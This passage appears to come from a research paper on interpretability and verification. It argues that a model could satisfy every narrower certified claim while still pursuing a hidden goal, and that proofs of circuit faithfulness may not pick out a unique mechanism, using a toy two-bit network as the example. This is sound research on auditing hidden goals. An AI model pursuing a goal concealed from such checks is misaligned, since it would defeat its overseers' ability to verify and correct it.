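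"Hidden goal" still has no agreed definition, and certifying narrower claims about a model does not rule out a hidden goal. A goal is supposed to explain what a model would do in situations that have not arisen, so a model could satisfy any list of narrower claims and still pursue the goal in a way the list leaves out.

Even a proof that a circuit is faithful may not identify *the* mechanism. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two input bits and six components, whose output always equals the second bit. The first component alone reproduces this output for every input, and so do the second and fourth together. Valid proofs could therefore show that either circuit is enough to explain the behaviour, although all six components feed into the full network's output.
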